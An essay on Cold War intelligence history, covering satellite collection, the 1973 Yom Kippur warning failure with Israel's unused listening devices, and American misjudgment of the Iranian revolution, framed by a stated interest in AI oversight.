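# Technical Collection and the Loss of Human Judgment in Intelligence Agencies, with Lessons for AI Oversight

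## How intelligence agencies collect information and judge it

Intelligence agencies find out what other governments and armed groups want to keep secret, and judge what it means. Until the middle of the twentieth century, they learned most of it from people. Since the 1960s, the larger agencies have spent much of their money on satellites, listening stations and, later, software to search the data these collect. Officials and historians have argued for decades over how this has affected the agencies' judgment. The argument matters to more people now that companies and governments let AI systems do some of their monitoring and assessment.

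Much of the public record on intelligence comes from the United States, which has eighteen intelligence organisations. They include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits agents abroad and employs analysts at home, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications.

### Where the information comes from

Agencies sort information by how they got it. Human intelligence, or HUMINT, comes from people, chiefly recruited agents, defectors and contacts. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?*, HUMINT is the oldest method and was the primary source until the technical revolution of the mid to late twentieth century. Most of the people who collect it are military attachés and debriefers who work openly.

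Technical collection means gathering information by machine. Its two main branches are signals intelligence (SIGINT), which covers intercepted communications and electronic emissions such as radar pulses, and imagery, which covers photographs and other images taken from satellites, aircraft or drones. Analysts decide what the information means and how sure they can be of it. All-source analysts do this using every kind of information together.

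### From a question to a decision

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides the intelligence process into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. The American count of Soviet missiles in 1961 is a good example of these steps because much of the paperwork is now public.

Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, wanted to size America's force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) against the Soviet one, as John Gresham writes for Warfare History Network. He needed an estimate of the Soviet force, but the agencies could not agree on one. In 1960 the CIA had forecast that the Soviets would have 150 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy had forecast 50 and the Air Force 200, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

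Somebody then has to turn the question into instructions. For a satellite, this means choosing what to photograph in a very large country, and people choose targets based on what they already suspect. Analysts' suspicions about Soviet missile sites were a mediocre guide. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a September estimate in the Office of the Historian's papers, lists five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes. Analysts had suspected three of these sites beforehand, but not Yoshkar-Ola or Kostroma, and many other areas they had suspected turned out to be empty. Photographing a wide area can correct such guesses by revealing sites that nobody thought to target, which a narrowly targeted source would miss.

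Collecting information by satellite requires little human judgment during the collection step, while recruiting an agent depends almost entirely on it. A case officer, the CIA employee who handles agents, has to find a person with access to secrets, assess that person's character and motives, build a relationship and then make the offer.

Collected material is raw and has to be processed. Technicians develop film and decode messages, and translators decide whether an ambiguous phrase in an intercepted call is an order or a complaint. In 1961, photo interpreters had to recognise a missile complex in Soviet woodland. This was easier because the installations at the Soviet test range closely resembled the deployed ones.

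The American list of steps leaves out source validation, which means checking whether a source, human or technical, is what it seems and can obtain the information it reports. The Butler Committee's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the British inquiry into intelligence on Iraq, treats validation as a separate stage between collection and analysis. An agent may invent reports or be controlled by the other side. A camera cannot invent anything, but an adversary who knows when it will pass can arrange what it photographs.

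In 1961, analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be based, and they estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States. The low figure allowed for a token force of a few launchers, and the high figure for some working complexes that nobody had yet found. The official estimate in June had been 50 to 100, but within months the people who made it thought it was too high, as a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian shows. The head of Air Force intelligence also saw the new evidence but held out for about 50, so even this celebrated success of satellite counting left people disagreeing over what to infer about the places they had not seen.

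The last step is getting the judgment to someone who can use it. When the judgment is about an attack, this step is called warning. Cynthia Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the Department of Defense, distinguishes two kinds in *Warning Intelligence*. Tactical warning comes when the attack has begun or can no longer be called off. Strategic warning comes early enough for a government to do something, but agencies seldom deliver it as one clear alarm. They issue a series of reports, most of them hedged. The decision-maker has to receive the warning, recognize it as one and trust the agency enough to act. Warning can therefore fail because the agency did not foresee an event that its government relied on it to foresee, or because it foresaw the event but could not persuade anyone to act.

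In 1976 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Activities, chaired by Frank Church, published the results of a long investigation of the American agencies. *The Foreign and Military Intelligence Operations of the United States* describes the official cycle and then calls it "barely recognizable" in practice. Customers rarely took the time to define what they needed, so managers relied on their own idea of what customers needed and, just as often, on what their own organisations could produce. Raw information had grown in volume and quality much faster than the capacity to analyse it. Analysts spent their days summarising new material, with little time or reward for insight. The committee's criticism concerned the balance between collection and analysis more than the balance between machines and spies.

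### Capabilities and intentions

Analysts distinguish an adversary's capabilities, what it is able to do, from its intentions, what it has decided or wishes to do. The two can differ widely. As the Butler Committee used the term, a country with a chemical weapons capability has the knowledge, facilities and raw materials to make such weapons, but may never have made one.

Machines are good at detecting capabilities because many capabilities are large objects that take a long time to build. The analysts of 1961 estimated that a Soviet missile site needed more than eighteen months to come into service, and it was visible from above throughout. A decision leaves nothing comparable for a satellite to photograph. *The Intelligence Cycle*, a CIA introduction for general readers, gives the example of counting the aircraft at a foreign base from a satellite picture. The analyst must then work out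 why they are there and what may happen next, and can't settle either question from the picture.

American estimates of Soviet forces went wrong in both directions because of this. At an air display in 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the stand more than once, in different formations. Western analysts concluded that at least 20 were flying and, by their usual rules of thumb, that up to 40 existed. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history with declassified estimates attached, traces the "bomber gap" scare to that display. The scare lasted until the end of 1957 partly because the agencies also believed that Soviet leaders wanted a large bomber fleet. In March 1956 they built that belief into their forecast for 1959. But Moscow had decided by the late 1950s to concentrate on missiles, and it built fewer than 100 Bisons. The forecasters of 1956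 had named a switch to missiles as one of the things that might prove them wrong.

Satellites solved the problem of counting Soviet missile launchers, but not of forecasting how many would be deployed. Even with excellent pictures, the agencies underestimated future Soviet ICBM deployments through the 1960s by about as many launchers as they had overestimated them in the decade before. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* attributes this to forecasters underestimating how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States. The error was smaller than the earlier one as a share of the Soviet force, which had grown a great deal, and forecasts for the near term were better than those for several years out.

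Unlike most technical collection, intercepted communications can reveal a target's intentions as directly as a spy could. Analysts can learn about equipment from a radar pulse, but a telephone call or a coded order can contain the plan itself. This depends on the target discussing the plan on a channel that someone can intercept and read, and on the listeners believing what they hear. American services had broken a Japanese code before Pearl Harbor, but the attack still surprised the country.

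Human sources cannot always reveal intentions either. An agent may be too junior to know the plan, or may be lying about it, and sometimes the leaders have not yet made up their minds. But a well-placed agent can report wishes and arguments that never take physical form. The 1961 missile estimate, for example, mostly concerns launch pads and construction, but it also cites clandestine sources for something photographs could not have shown, that Soviet field forces were pressing to get their own medium- and intermediate-range missiles.

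Kevin O'Connell advocates technical programmes in *The Role of Science and Technology in Transforming American Intelligence*, but he concedes most of this. He thinks the dominance of these programmes may leave the United States less able to understand an adversary's motives. He also thinks the agencies use technology far more to collect data than to make sense of it, and that nothing replaces human judgment in assessing human behaviour.

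### Why governments turned to machines

The older methods were working badly. The Soviet Union of the 1950s was a closed society with police everywhere, and the CIA's historians describe human reporting on most Soviet targets, including military ones, as problematic. Early in the Cold War, the United States sent agents, mostly refugees, into the East to watch for signs of war. It also kept in contact with Ukrainian guerrillas until Soviet security forces wiped them out in the early 1950s. Even successful agents risked execution. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer, gave the West missile secrets, some of which went into the September 1961 estimate, and the Soviets executed him.

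A satellite could photograph a missile complex that woods hid from anyone on the ground, and it risked nobody's life. CORONA, the first American photographic satellite programme, returned its first film in August 1960. That flight covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier flights of the U-2 spy plane combined. The first cameras could make out objects about 40 feet across and the last ones objects of 5 to 7 feet, according to *CORONA*, an account by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites. The programme's pictures showed that the Soviets had far fewer strategic missiles than Americans had feared. President Lyndon Johnson was pleased enough with the satellites to talk about them in public in 1967. "They let me know how many missiles the enemy has," he said, according to an NRO memo on disclosures.

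*Change and Routinization, 1961-1970*, part of a history of the CIA written for the Church committee, describes how the agency kept its agents but gave them different work once it had satellites. Satellites could locate Soviet missiles and factories, which agents had never managed to do, so the CIA pointed its agents at narrower targets such as weapons research. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the agency used U-2 flights over Cuba and reconnaissance over the Soviet Union, and supplemented them with agents in both countries.

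### The claim in four links

In the popular version of what came next, agencies fell in love with their machines, let their spies and analysts wither, and paid for it in disasters. That is really four claims, and each depends on the one before:

1. Agencies shifted money and staff from human sources and analysts to technical collection.
2. The shift weakened their judgment.
3. Weaker judgment caused failures of warning.
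4. Recovery was slow and expensive.

Any of the four claims could be false even if the earlier ones are true. Even the shift takes some care to establish from budgets. James Schlesinger was already complaining about the cost of collection in a 1971 review for the White House, yet between 1962 and 1970 the CIA's clandestine service took an average of 52 percent of the agency's budget. This does not refute the shift, because much of the money went on paramilitary and political operations rather than collection, and because the CIA was a small part of a much larger intelligence community. But totals for "spies" or "machines" are hard to interpret without knowing what the money bought.

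Any claim that judgment got weaker has to be measured against earlier judgment, which was not very good. US agencies overestimated the Soviet bomber force in the 1950s, an error known as the bomber gap, before there were any satellites and when they had few machines to rely on.

Causation is even harder to establish. Grabo found that inadequate analysis, more than poor collection, was often the main cause of warning failures, which partly supports the popular story. But analysts can go wrong for reasons unrelated to technology, and a government can ignore a good warning. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures at all. Grabo also noticed a bias in the evidence. When a warning works, often nothing happens, so nobody holds an inquiry. A collection of famous failures will therefore make any method look worse than it was.

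Assessing an agency's recovery includes looking at the money and time it spends rebuilding what it cut or let decay, and at the performance it loses in the meantime. The CIA's experience gives a reason to expect rebuilding to take a long time. Its case officers spent about ten years finding and recruiting agents before the clandestine service became less dependent, by the early 1960s, on what friendly governments chose to pass along.

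## The American shift to technical collection and the CIA staff cuts of 1977

The United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from space for more than eight years when Richard Nixon won the presidency in November 1968. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, wrote in *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President-Elect Nixon* (Helms, 1969) that he was generally satisfied with what the agencies knew about foreign military forces. He asked for a new satellite that could send its pictures to Washington almost instantly, and warned that it would be expensive and might overload the facilities for interpreting photographs. He was vaguer about political forecasting, writing that the resources for research and analysis needed a review and could "perhaps be strengthened".

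Nixon's staff were less content. They wondered why the agencies were so slow to take advantage of satellites and computers, according to *A Look Back … The Landmark Schlesinger Report, 1971*, a short CIA history published in 2008. Late in 1970 they gave the question to James Schlesinger, an assistant director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). He worked with the staff of the National Security Council and finished in March 1971. OMB's *A Review of the Intelligence Community* (1971) opens with two trends it calls disturbing. The cost of intelligence had almost doubled in a decade, despite falling over the previous two years, and its scope and quality had not improved to match.

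### How data took the place of analysis

Schlesinger and his colleagues traced the problem to the division of labour that Congress and the White House set up in the late 1940s. The CIA ran agents and dealt with non-military matters, the National Security Agency later took charge of intercepted communications, and the armed services collected military intelligence. Satellite photography and intercepting signals from missiles in flight fitted none of these categories. Nobody had the authority to assign the new methods, so the agencies competed for them. The director of central intelligence ran the CIA and nominally headed the whole intelligence community, but he directly controlled only 15 percent of the community's budget, while the Defense Department controlled the rest.

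Competition produced much duplication. The CIA and the Defense Department both flew aircraft that took photographs, and other aircraft competed with satellites to pick up electronic emissions. When a system became outdated, a military command often took it over and kept it running. Secrecy made programmes harder to compare, because officials cleared for one often could not see what a rival programme did. The board meant to advise the director consisted mostly of people who ran collection or wrote reports, and they avoided asking hard questions about each other's programmes.

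Each agency came to see more collection as its way to survive and grow, so when a customer complained that a report was poor, the agency was likely to treat the complaint as a reason to gather more data. Hardly anyone asked whether a small further reduction in uncertainty was worth the price, or whether better analysis of the existing data would have helped more.

Customers made matters worse. Reports were free to them, so they asked for more than the analysts could do well and set no priorities. The offices that wrote the reports did not know what customers would want next, so they encouraged collectors to send everything, and analysts were swamped. Analysts also had poor career prospects. Even at the CIA, a good analyst often had to become a supervisor to be promoted. The reviewers thought that under these conditions hypotheses hardened into dogma and nobody looked for data to test them.

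Growth in raw intelligence had therefore become "a proxy for improved analysis, inference, and estimation". The proxy was attractive partly because an agency can count its photographs and intercepts but, as Schlesinger and his colleagues admitted, nobody knew how to measure the benefits of intelligence.

The reviewers made an exception for satellite photography, which had greatly improved American knowledge of what potential enemies' forces could do. Other forms of expanded collection had not similarly improved knowledge of foreign powers' intentions, doctrines and politics. But the reviewers also included photographs in the growing pile of raw material that served as a substitute for thinking.

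As evidence they listed unpleasant possibilities that the agencies had recently tended to overlook:

- North Vietnam's large-scale use of Sihanoukville, a port in Cambodia, to move supplies to its forces
- a continued build-up of the SS-9, a large Soviet ICBM, and the chance that the Soviets would fit it with several separately aimed warheads
- Soviet willingness to invade Czechoslovakia, as happened in 1968
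- Soviet willingness to send forces to the Middle East

Only the last two on the list are plainly about intentions. Sihanoukville was about shipments and the SS-9 about missiles, physical things that technical collection should be fairly good at finding. So the list doesn't fit the usual complaint that technical collection can't reveal intentions. The reviewers' explanation was that analysts had considered too few hypotheses, which can happen with any kind of source.

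The list is also weak evidence. Schlesinger and his colleagues did not work through any of the four cases to show that too much data, or too little time to read it, caused the mistake. They did not compare the record with an earlier period, such as the years of the bomber gap. And Schlesinger was a budget official looking for savings, so he would have welcomed a finding that expensive collection had grown beyond what was useful.

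Still, I would not dismiss the review on that account, and neither have later readers. -->

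## Israel in 1973: a listening system believed to be switched on

Schlesinger and his colleagues had feared that analysts swamped with raw material would let their hypotheses become dogma. Israel's analysts held such a hypothesis in October 1973, and they kept it despite a good deal of accurate information. On 6 October, the fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal while Syria attacked on the Golan Heights. Israel won the war, but 2,656 Israelis died, according to Ginsburg's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

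Israel needed early warning more than most countries because reservists made up three quarters of its army. David Elazar, the chief of staff, told ministers on the morning of the attack that he needed 24 hours to call them all up, according to minutes translated in the Center for Israel Education's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010). On the Golan that day, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones. After the war the government asked a commission under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice, to find out what had gone wrong, and much of this section draws on its findings and hearings.

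### What analysts thought Egypt needed

Military Intelligence, the army directorate that wrote Israel's national estimates, assumed that Egypt would not start a war until it could strike deep inside Israel from the air, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis call this assumption "the conception". The Agranat Commission included a third belief, that the head of Military Intelligence would see war coming early enough for Israel to call up the reserves, and found no basis for it.

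The belief about Egypt rested on good evidence. A former Military Intelligence researcher, writing for the Israeli organisation ICGS, says Israel had obtained records of meetings between Egyptian and Soviet leaders. The records indicated that Egypt felt unable to fight without long-range aircraft to hit Israeli air bases and Scud missiles to threaten Israeli cities. But in 1972 President Anwar Sadat settled on a smaller war that did not require deep air strikes. His army would cross the canal and hold a narrow strip under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and he would use the shock to force negotiations over the land Egypt had lost in 1967. Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, uses the declassified Agranat report to show that Military Intelligence noticed the new missiles arriving and reported them. Israel's generals still relied on Egyptian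 generals' pessimism in 1971 and 1972 about their own chances.

Signs of an attack then accumulated. By 29 September, Israeli listeners had intercepted radio traffic from field networks too elaborate for a routine exercise, and analysts had noticed the largest stockpiling of ammunition yet. On 1 October, observers along the canal saw Egyptians clearing minefields and bringing up bridging equipment. Aerial photographs taken on 4 October showed an unprecedented build-up. That night the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria.

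Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, thought he was watching an exercise. Egypt had massed troops in 1971, 1972 and May 1973 without attacking, and he told the commission that an officer who sees this a fourth time will take it for a drill. On 5 October he told the General Staff that the chance of imminent war was "lower than low", according to the Times of Israel's *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe*.

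### The special means

Israel's leaders had another reason to stay calm. Commandos had planted secret listening devices in Egypt, and officials called them the "special means of collection" or the country's insurance policy. Much about them remains classified. The American writer Howard Blum describes battery-powered devices on telephone and cable lines buried outside Cairo, which let operators in Israel hear calls as well as conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. According to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, which quotes Blum, the commander of the army's signals intelligence unit, Yoel Ben Porat, was relying on these devices when he promised Prime Minister Golda Meir in 1972 that she could count on a timely warning.

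The special means seemed to work well in May 1973. Egypt held a large exercise, Israel prepared for war, and the listeners picked up evidence that it was only a drill. Senior officers came to expect at least 48 hours' notice of a real attack. That summer, however, the Egyptians found some Israeli equipment. Israel Hayom reports that this equipment had no direct link to the special means, while the Wilson Quarterly (2014) quotes Uri Bar-Joseph, a professor at the University of Haifa, as writing that it was one of them. Either way, Israel began using the devices only occasionally, to avoid losing them, and only Zeira could order them switched on.

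In the week before the war, Zeira's subordinates asked him to switch on the listening system. Menachem Digli, who ran the collection department, testified that he asked two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday. Digli did not expect war either, but he thought the situation was unusual enough to justify using everything Israel had. Zeira refused, as he confirmed to the commission.

Zeira's superiors thought the devices were on. Ben Porat recalled Elazar saying that he had asked Zeira twice that week whether all sources were in use, and that Zeira had said yes. Elazar knew what the devices could do, so when he heard no warning from them, he concluded that all was well. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan testified that he had been certain they were active, and that this was largely why he was confident Egypt could not plan a war unnoticed, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices'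 in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*. On the morning of 5 October, Dayan asked whether there was anything unusual on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira answered, "Totally quiet."

Bar-Joseph, in *The “Special Means of Collection”* (2013), uses this misunderstanding to explain why Israel failed to mobilise despite its wealth of information. He has since said he thinks Zeira misled his superiors deliberately. The testimony fits his account, but the witnesses had careers and reputations to protect, and Elazar and Dayan both had reason to say a subordinate had misled them. The historian Yigal Kipnis gives more weight to diplomacy, arguing that Dayan and Meir expected a new round of talks and did not want a war weeks before an election. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan’s Voice*, agrees that the devices were off and that Zeira misled people, but argues that Dayan knew they were off and wanted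 Egypt and Syria to strike first. That reading contradicts Dayan's sworn account and relies heavily on his supposed political aims.

### Zeira's defence

Zeira told the commission that he would activate the devices only in "a situation of uncertainty", because each use risked exposing them. He said he had felt uncertain only twice: around 30 September, after one piece of intelligence, and on the night of 4 October, when he learned of the Soviet evacuation. In between, he had no doubt that he was seeing an exercise. He considered the decision his own and did not like referring such decisions to his superiors. He also said that his answer to Dayan had not referred to the special means.

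He also argued that the devices would not have helped. In 2013 he told Israel Hayom that he had a document from the operator showing that they ran for more than nine hours, from Thursday night until 11 on Friday morning, and produced nothing of value. Kipnis has seen classified material that supports this. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated the devices, insists that Zeira authorised only a technical check, to end by 6 a.m. Digli put the first real use at midnight on Friday, 14 hours before the attack.

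People who worked on the Egyptian front disagree about what full use of the devices would have achieved. Uri Naaman, then a young lieutenant in Military Intelligence, remembers that once they were finally on, they confirmed that Egypt was preparing for war. Zeira testified that they gave no such sign until the fighting began. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for signals intelligence on Egypt, thinks they would have added nothing to what Israel already had.

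The weakest part of Zeira's defence was his rule for using the devices, which was to wait until he felt unsure. He had told the commission that they were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong. But analysts who are badly wrong are often confident, and a chief who trusts them will be confident too, so the rule kept the devices out of use in the situation they were meant for.

### What silence was worth

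The more likely silence would be before an attack, the less it should reassure anyone. The odds of war after hearing nothing equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the chance of silence if war is coming and divided by the chance of silence if it is not.

Suppose an official puts the chance of war at 10 percent (the numbers here are invented) and believes the devices would catch signs of a real attack nine times in ten and never give a false alarm. Silence should then lower the estimate to about 1 percent. If the devices are off, they are silent whether or not an attack is coming, so the estimate should stay at 10 percent. If they are on but would catch the attack only one time in five, silence should lower it to about 8 percent.

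Elazar and Dayan reasoned as if they were in the first situation, but for most of the week they were in the second. If Zeira's document is right, they were in something like the third by Friday morning, and "totally quiet" would then have been a true report from working equipment, little more than a day before the attack. Kipnis says that the Egyptians knew Israel was listening and sent the order to switch from exercise to attack on paper, in envelopes. Sadat had told almost nobody the date. So Dayan needed to know what the devices could be expected to pick up, as well as whether they were on.

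The success in May did not show whether the devices would detect an attack, because Egypt was not about to attack then. The listeners had also heard positive evidence of a drill, which is much stronger than hearing nothing.

### The officers who disagreed

Some officers read the ordinary evidence correctly. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence section of Southern Command, wrote on 1 and 3 October that the Egyptian exercise might be a cover for war. His superior, David Gedalia, accepted the official view and did not pass the papers on. The intelligence chiefs of the navy and Northern Command also suspected war, although the Northern Command chief had not seen some of the most secret material. One report of a coming attack never reached Elazar because it seemed illogical, according to testimony in Israel National News' *Yom Kippur War*. The Jerusalem Post's *Protocols show officer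 reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that another officer was punished for speaking up.

Not everyone who had doubts was silenced. Ephraim Lapid, then deputy head of collection, recalls meetings run by Zeira's deputy at which participants were free to object to the official estimate, but nobody did. Milshtein (2026) reports in *50 years and one day* that Bar-Joseph nevertheless stresses how many people dissented in 1973, in contrast to 2023, when he thinks most of the directorate was wrong.

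Ben-Zvi doubts that the leaders misread Arab intentions for as long as the usual story implies. Dayan began to fear a Syrian attack in late September and had the Golan reinforced. In Ben-Zvi's account, nearly everyone but Zeira expected war on both fronts by the morning of 5 October, and their worse mistake was about capabilities, because they thought the regular army could hold until the reserves arrived. This is persuasive for Syria but less so for Egypt, partly because Ben-Zvi dates the decisive warning from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, a day too early.

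### Ashraf Marwan

That warning came from Ashraf Marwan, a spy who was the son-in-law of Egypt's previous president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and a close aide to Sadat. He had offered his services to Israel in London in 1970 and supplied high-quality secret documents, including records that supported the conception. His forecasts were less reliable. Between June 1972 and July 1973 he gave several dates for an attack that never came, and in September 1973 he reported that Sadat planned to attack at the end of the year.

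Late on 4 October, Marwan asked for an urgent meeting about war. His handler telegraphed an aide to the Mossad's chief, Zvi Zamir, but the warning was not passed on, according to Lappin's *Declassified Yom Kippur war papers reveal failures*. Zamir met Marwan in London the following night. Zamir's report, translated in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, gave a 99 percent chance of a joint attack towards evening on 6 October. It described the bridges over the canal and an initial advance of about 10 kilometres.

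The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* recounts that Meir's military secretary woke her with the news at 3:50 a.m. At a meeting just after eight, Zeira still doubted that Sadat would attack. Dayan wanted a partial call-up, but Meir sided with Elazar, who wanted to mobilize 200,000 men. The attack began at about two in the afternoon, some four hours earlier than the Israelis expected.

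Israelis still argue about whether Marwan was working for Egypt. The ICGS article argues that he was, because he did not report the change of plan in 1972 and his warning came too late to stop the crossing. Ginsburg credits him with an earlier warning on 1 October, but the ICGS chronology rules this out. Shlomo Gazit, who took over Military Intelligence after the war, also called Marwan the centre of Egypt's deception, in remarks released after Gazit's death. Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy* quotes those remarks alongside an Israeli newspaper investigation that reached the same conclusion, which the Mossad called baseless.

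Bar-Joseph argues in *A Question of Loyalty* that the case against Marwan is groundless. Zeira had an interest in promoting it, since a double agent would share the blame. In 2007 an arbitrator found that Zeira had leaked Marwan's identity to journalists, as Bar-Joseph recounts in *The intelligence chief who went fishing in the cold*. The telegram also suggests that Marwan was a genuine agent. In it he said Israel might prevent the attack by broadcasting that it knew the plan, which would be odd advice from a man protecting an Egyptian surprise attack. But the telegram doesn't account for his omissions over the previous year.

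### Why this was not a case of machines replacing spies

Israel still relied on human sources. Marwan, whatever his loyalty, was its agent in Sadat's circle, and Israeli leaders listened to him closely. King Hussein of Jordan also met Meir in secret on 25 September and warned her of war. Technical collection had not failed entirely either, since intercepts and photographs supplied some of the best evidence of an attack.

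Relying on one trusted source harmed judgment, whether the source was a machine or a person. The ICGS author, who worked in Military Intelligence's research department at the time, thinks his colleagues held back a warning in the last week partly because they had not heard one from Marwan. They were treating the lack of a warning from a spy the same way Elazar treated the lack of one from the special means.

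The reforms that followed dealt mainly with how Israel judged its information. Military Intelligence created a unit to argue against accepted assessments, and the prime minister gained a personal intelligence adviser.

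## Iran in 1978: listening posts that depended on the Shah

Some of America's most important posts for listening to Soviet missile tests stood in northern Iran, and the CIA could keep them only as long as the country's monarch, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, allowed it. Israel, by contrast, had planted its listening devices in enemy territory without permission. Protests against the Shah spread through 1978, but the CIA did not conclude until early November that he might fall. He left Iran on 16 January 1979, and on 1 February Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric who had led the opposition from exile, returned to take power.

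Some evidence supports the common explanation that American officials avoided the Shah's opponents to protect their listening posts and the other activities he allowed. But that motive explains less of the failure than it first seems to.

### What the Tacksman sites collected

The CIA set up its first post, Tacksman I, in the late 1950s on the grounds of a palace where the Shah hunted, near Behshahr and close to the Caspian coast. Tacksman II followed in 1964 on a mountain near Kabkan, in the north-east. A tacksman was a Scottish tenant who paid rent to a clan chief, and the United States paid the Shah to use his land, according to The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop*.

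The main target was telemetry, the performance readings that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Kabkan was about 650 miles from the Soviet test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, much closer than other American stations. The Caspian post also ran a project called Melody, in which engineers pointed antennas at Soviet missiles in flight and caught radar signals bouncing off them. In FAS's *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases* (2024), one of the engineers recalls that Melody picked up signals from virtually every ground-based radar the Soviets used to track missiles, including some nearly a thousand miles away.

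All this was information about Soviet capabilities, and by the late 1970s it also had a diplomatic use. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons, and telemetry would help the Americans check that the Soviets were keeping to it.

The work needed few people. A former CIA analyst who served at Kabkan in 1973 and 1974 remembered 15 to 18 Americans on the mountain and three or four more resting at a base in the valley. Posts this small seem unlikely to have deprived the embassy of political officers. If they harmed human reporting, it was because they depended on the Shah.

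### The risk of meeting the opposition

The Shah could close the posts, and he disliked Americans talking to his opponents. Any such meeting therefore put the posts at some risk, and it seemed to offer little as long as American officials thought his rule was secure. But officials who avoided the opposition were unlikely to learn that it was not, so they continued to see little point in the meetings.

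The CIA's own post-mortem describes much of this circle. Robert Bowie, head of the agency's analytical arm, the National Foreign Assessment Center, commissioned it from John Devlin, a senior CIA analyst, and Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied misperception. Devlin and Jervis (1979), in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis mid-1977*, write that officials limited contacts with the opposition because of other American interests in Iran. Officials considered the contacts "not worth risking" something that censors have removed from the published text. The removed words could plausibly refer to the listening posts, but that is a guess.

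Jervis reports in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that Iranian internal politics was not on the priority list of the CIA's clandestine service. The security of the listening posts, communism in the region and terrorism against Americans mattered much more.

Writers disagree about whether there was a formal bargain. Byrne (2019), in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*, says Washington had for some time given in to the Shah's demand that American intelligence have no contact with the opposition. Jervis calls the usual version of this story wrong. He found no sign that the CIA or the State Department ever proposed a serious effort to study the opposition, or complained that restrictions prevented one. The listening posts may still have mattered, since concern about losing them could have kept officials from proposing such an effort, but their influence is difficult to separate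 from plain lack of interest.

The United States had other reasons to please the Shah. Britain announced in 1968 that it would withdraw from the Persian Gulf, and the Nixon administration chose Iran to guard the region in Britain's place. Iran was also a large buyer of American weapons. The United States would probably have been careful not to offend the Shah even without the listening posts.

### What Americans knew about Iranians

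The CIA had two analysts working on Iran's politics and two on its economy, and the pairs seldom talked to each other. Neither the Defense Intelligence Agency nor the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) had an expert on Iranian politics. This surprised Jervis, but he learned that it was normal. Only the Soviet Union and, to a lesser extent, China had more than a handful of analysts assigned to them.

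The CIA's senior political analyst on Iran knew the language and culture very well and had repeatedly asked for more reporting on religion. Khomeini's sermons circulated in Iran on cassette, and the analyst told the CIA's Tehran station where in the bazaar to look for them, but only one tape ever reached Washington.

According to Jervis, almost no Americans in Iran spoke good Farsi. But in *Crisis and Intelligence*, Kitchens reports that a senior embassy official recalled Farsi-speaking officers personally knowing at least one leader in every dissident group except the communists by September 1978. Still, embassy officers did not meet any religious leaders until March 1978, and their contacts were mostly from the Westernised middle class, which played only a small part in the revolution.

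Accounts also conflict over SAVAK, the Shah's security service. The CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran, in Senior Review Panel Report on Intelligence Judgments* (1984) states that long ties with SAVAK heavily influenced American views, and Bowie believed something similar. Jervis read the reports on Iranian politics that reached the analysts and found that almost none came from SAVAK, which had gathered a great deal about the protests but did not share it. The 1984 memo relies on conversations with officials over the years, so Jervis is the more reliable source on what the analysts received. SAVAK may still have shaped the outlook of Americans who dealt with it in person.

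Field reports on the demonstrations rarely gave basic facts, such as whether a crowd numbered 10,000 or 100,000, or what kinds of people were in it. Devlin and Jervis noticed that the word "hate" never appeared in official documents about the Shah, though millions of Iranians hated him.

The best evidence that wider contact would have helped comes from the American consulates outside Tehran, whose staff dealt every day with people from many parts of society. In February 1978 the embassy told Washington that it did not share the alarm of the consul in Tabriz. In May the consul in Shiraz wrote that feeling against the Shah ran "deep and broad in Iranian society". Devlin and Jervis point out that the consuls may have been gloomier than the embassy for other reasons, such as living in more rebellious cities.

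### The forecasts of August and September 1978

In an August study, the CIA judged that Iran "is not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation" (Balzer 2019, *Policy, Perception, and Misperception*). The agencies were also drafting a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint forecast for the government. The 23 August draft was titled "Iran: Continuity Through 1985". By 6 September the drafters had noted widespread riots, but they still thought the chance of these growing out of control was "relatively small", because the government could use as much force as it needed.

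Gary Sick, the White House aide responsible for Iran, was more worried. On 7 September he wrote to President Jimmy Carter that Iran "could be ripe for full-scale revolution". The next day, soldiers fired on a crowd in Tehran. The government said 87 people had died, while the opposition claimed thousands.

INR attached a dissent to the draft estimate on 11 September. Its analysts were "dubious" that the Shah could suppress urban violence without substantial force, and they thought force might enlarge the opposition and shake the army's loyalty. They saw a real but less than even chance that he would have to abdicate by 1985. According to Lim's *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*, the Defense Intelligence Agency said that month that he was likely "to remain actively in power over the next ten years".

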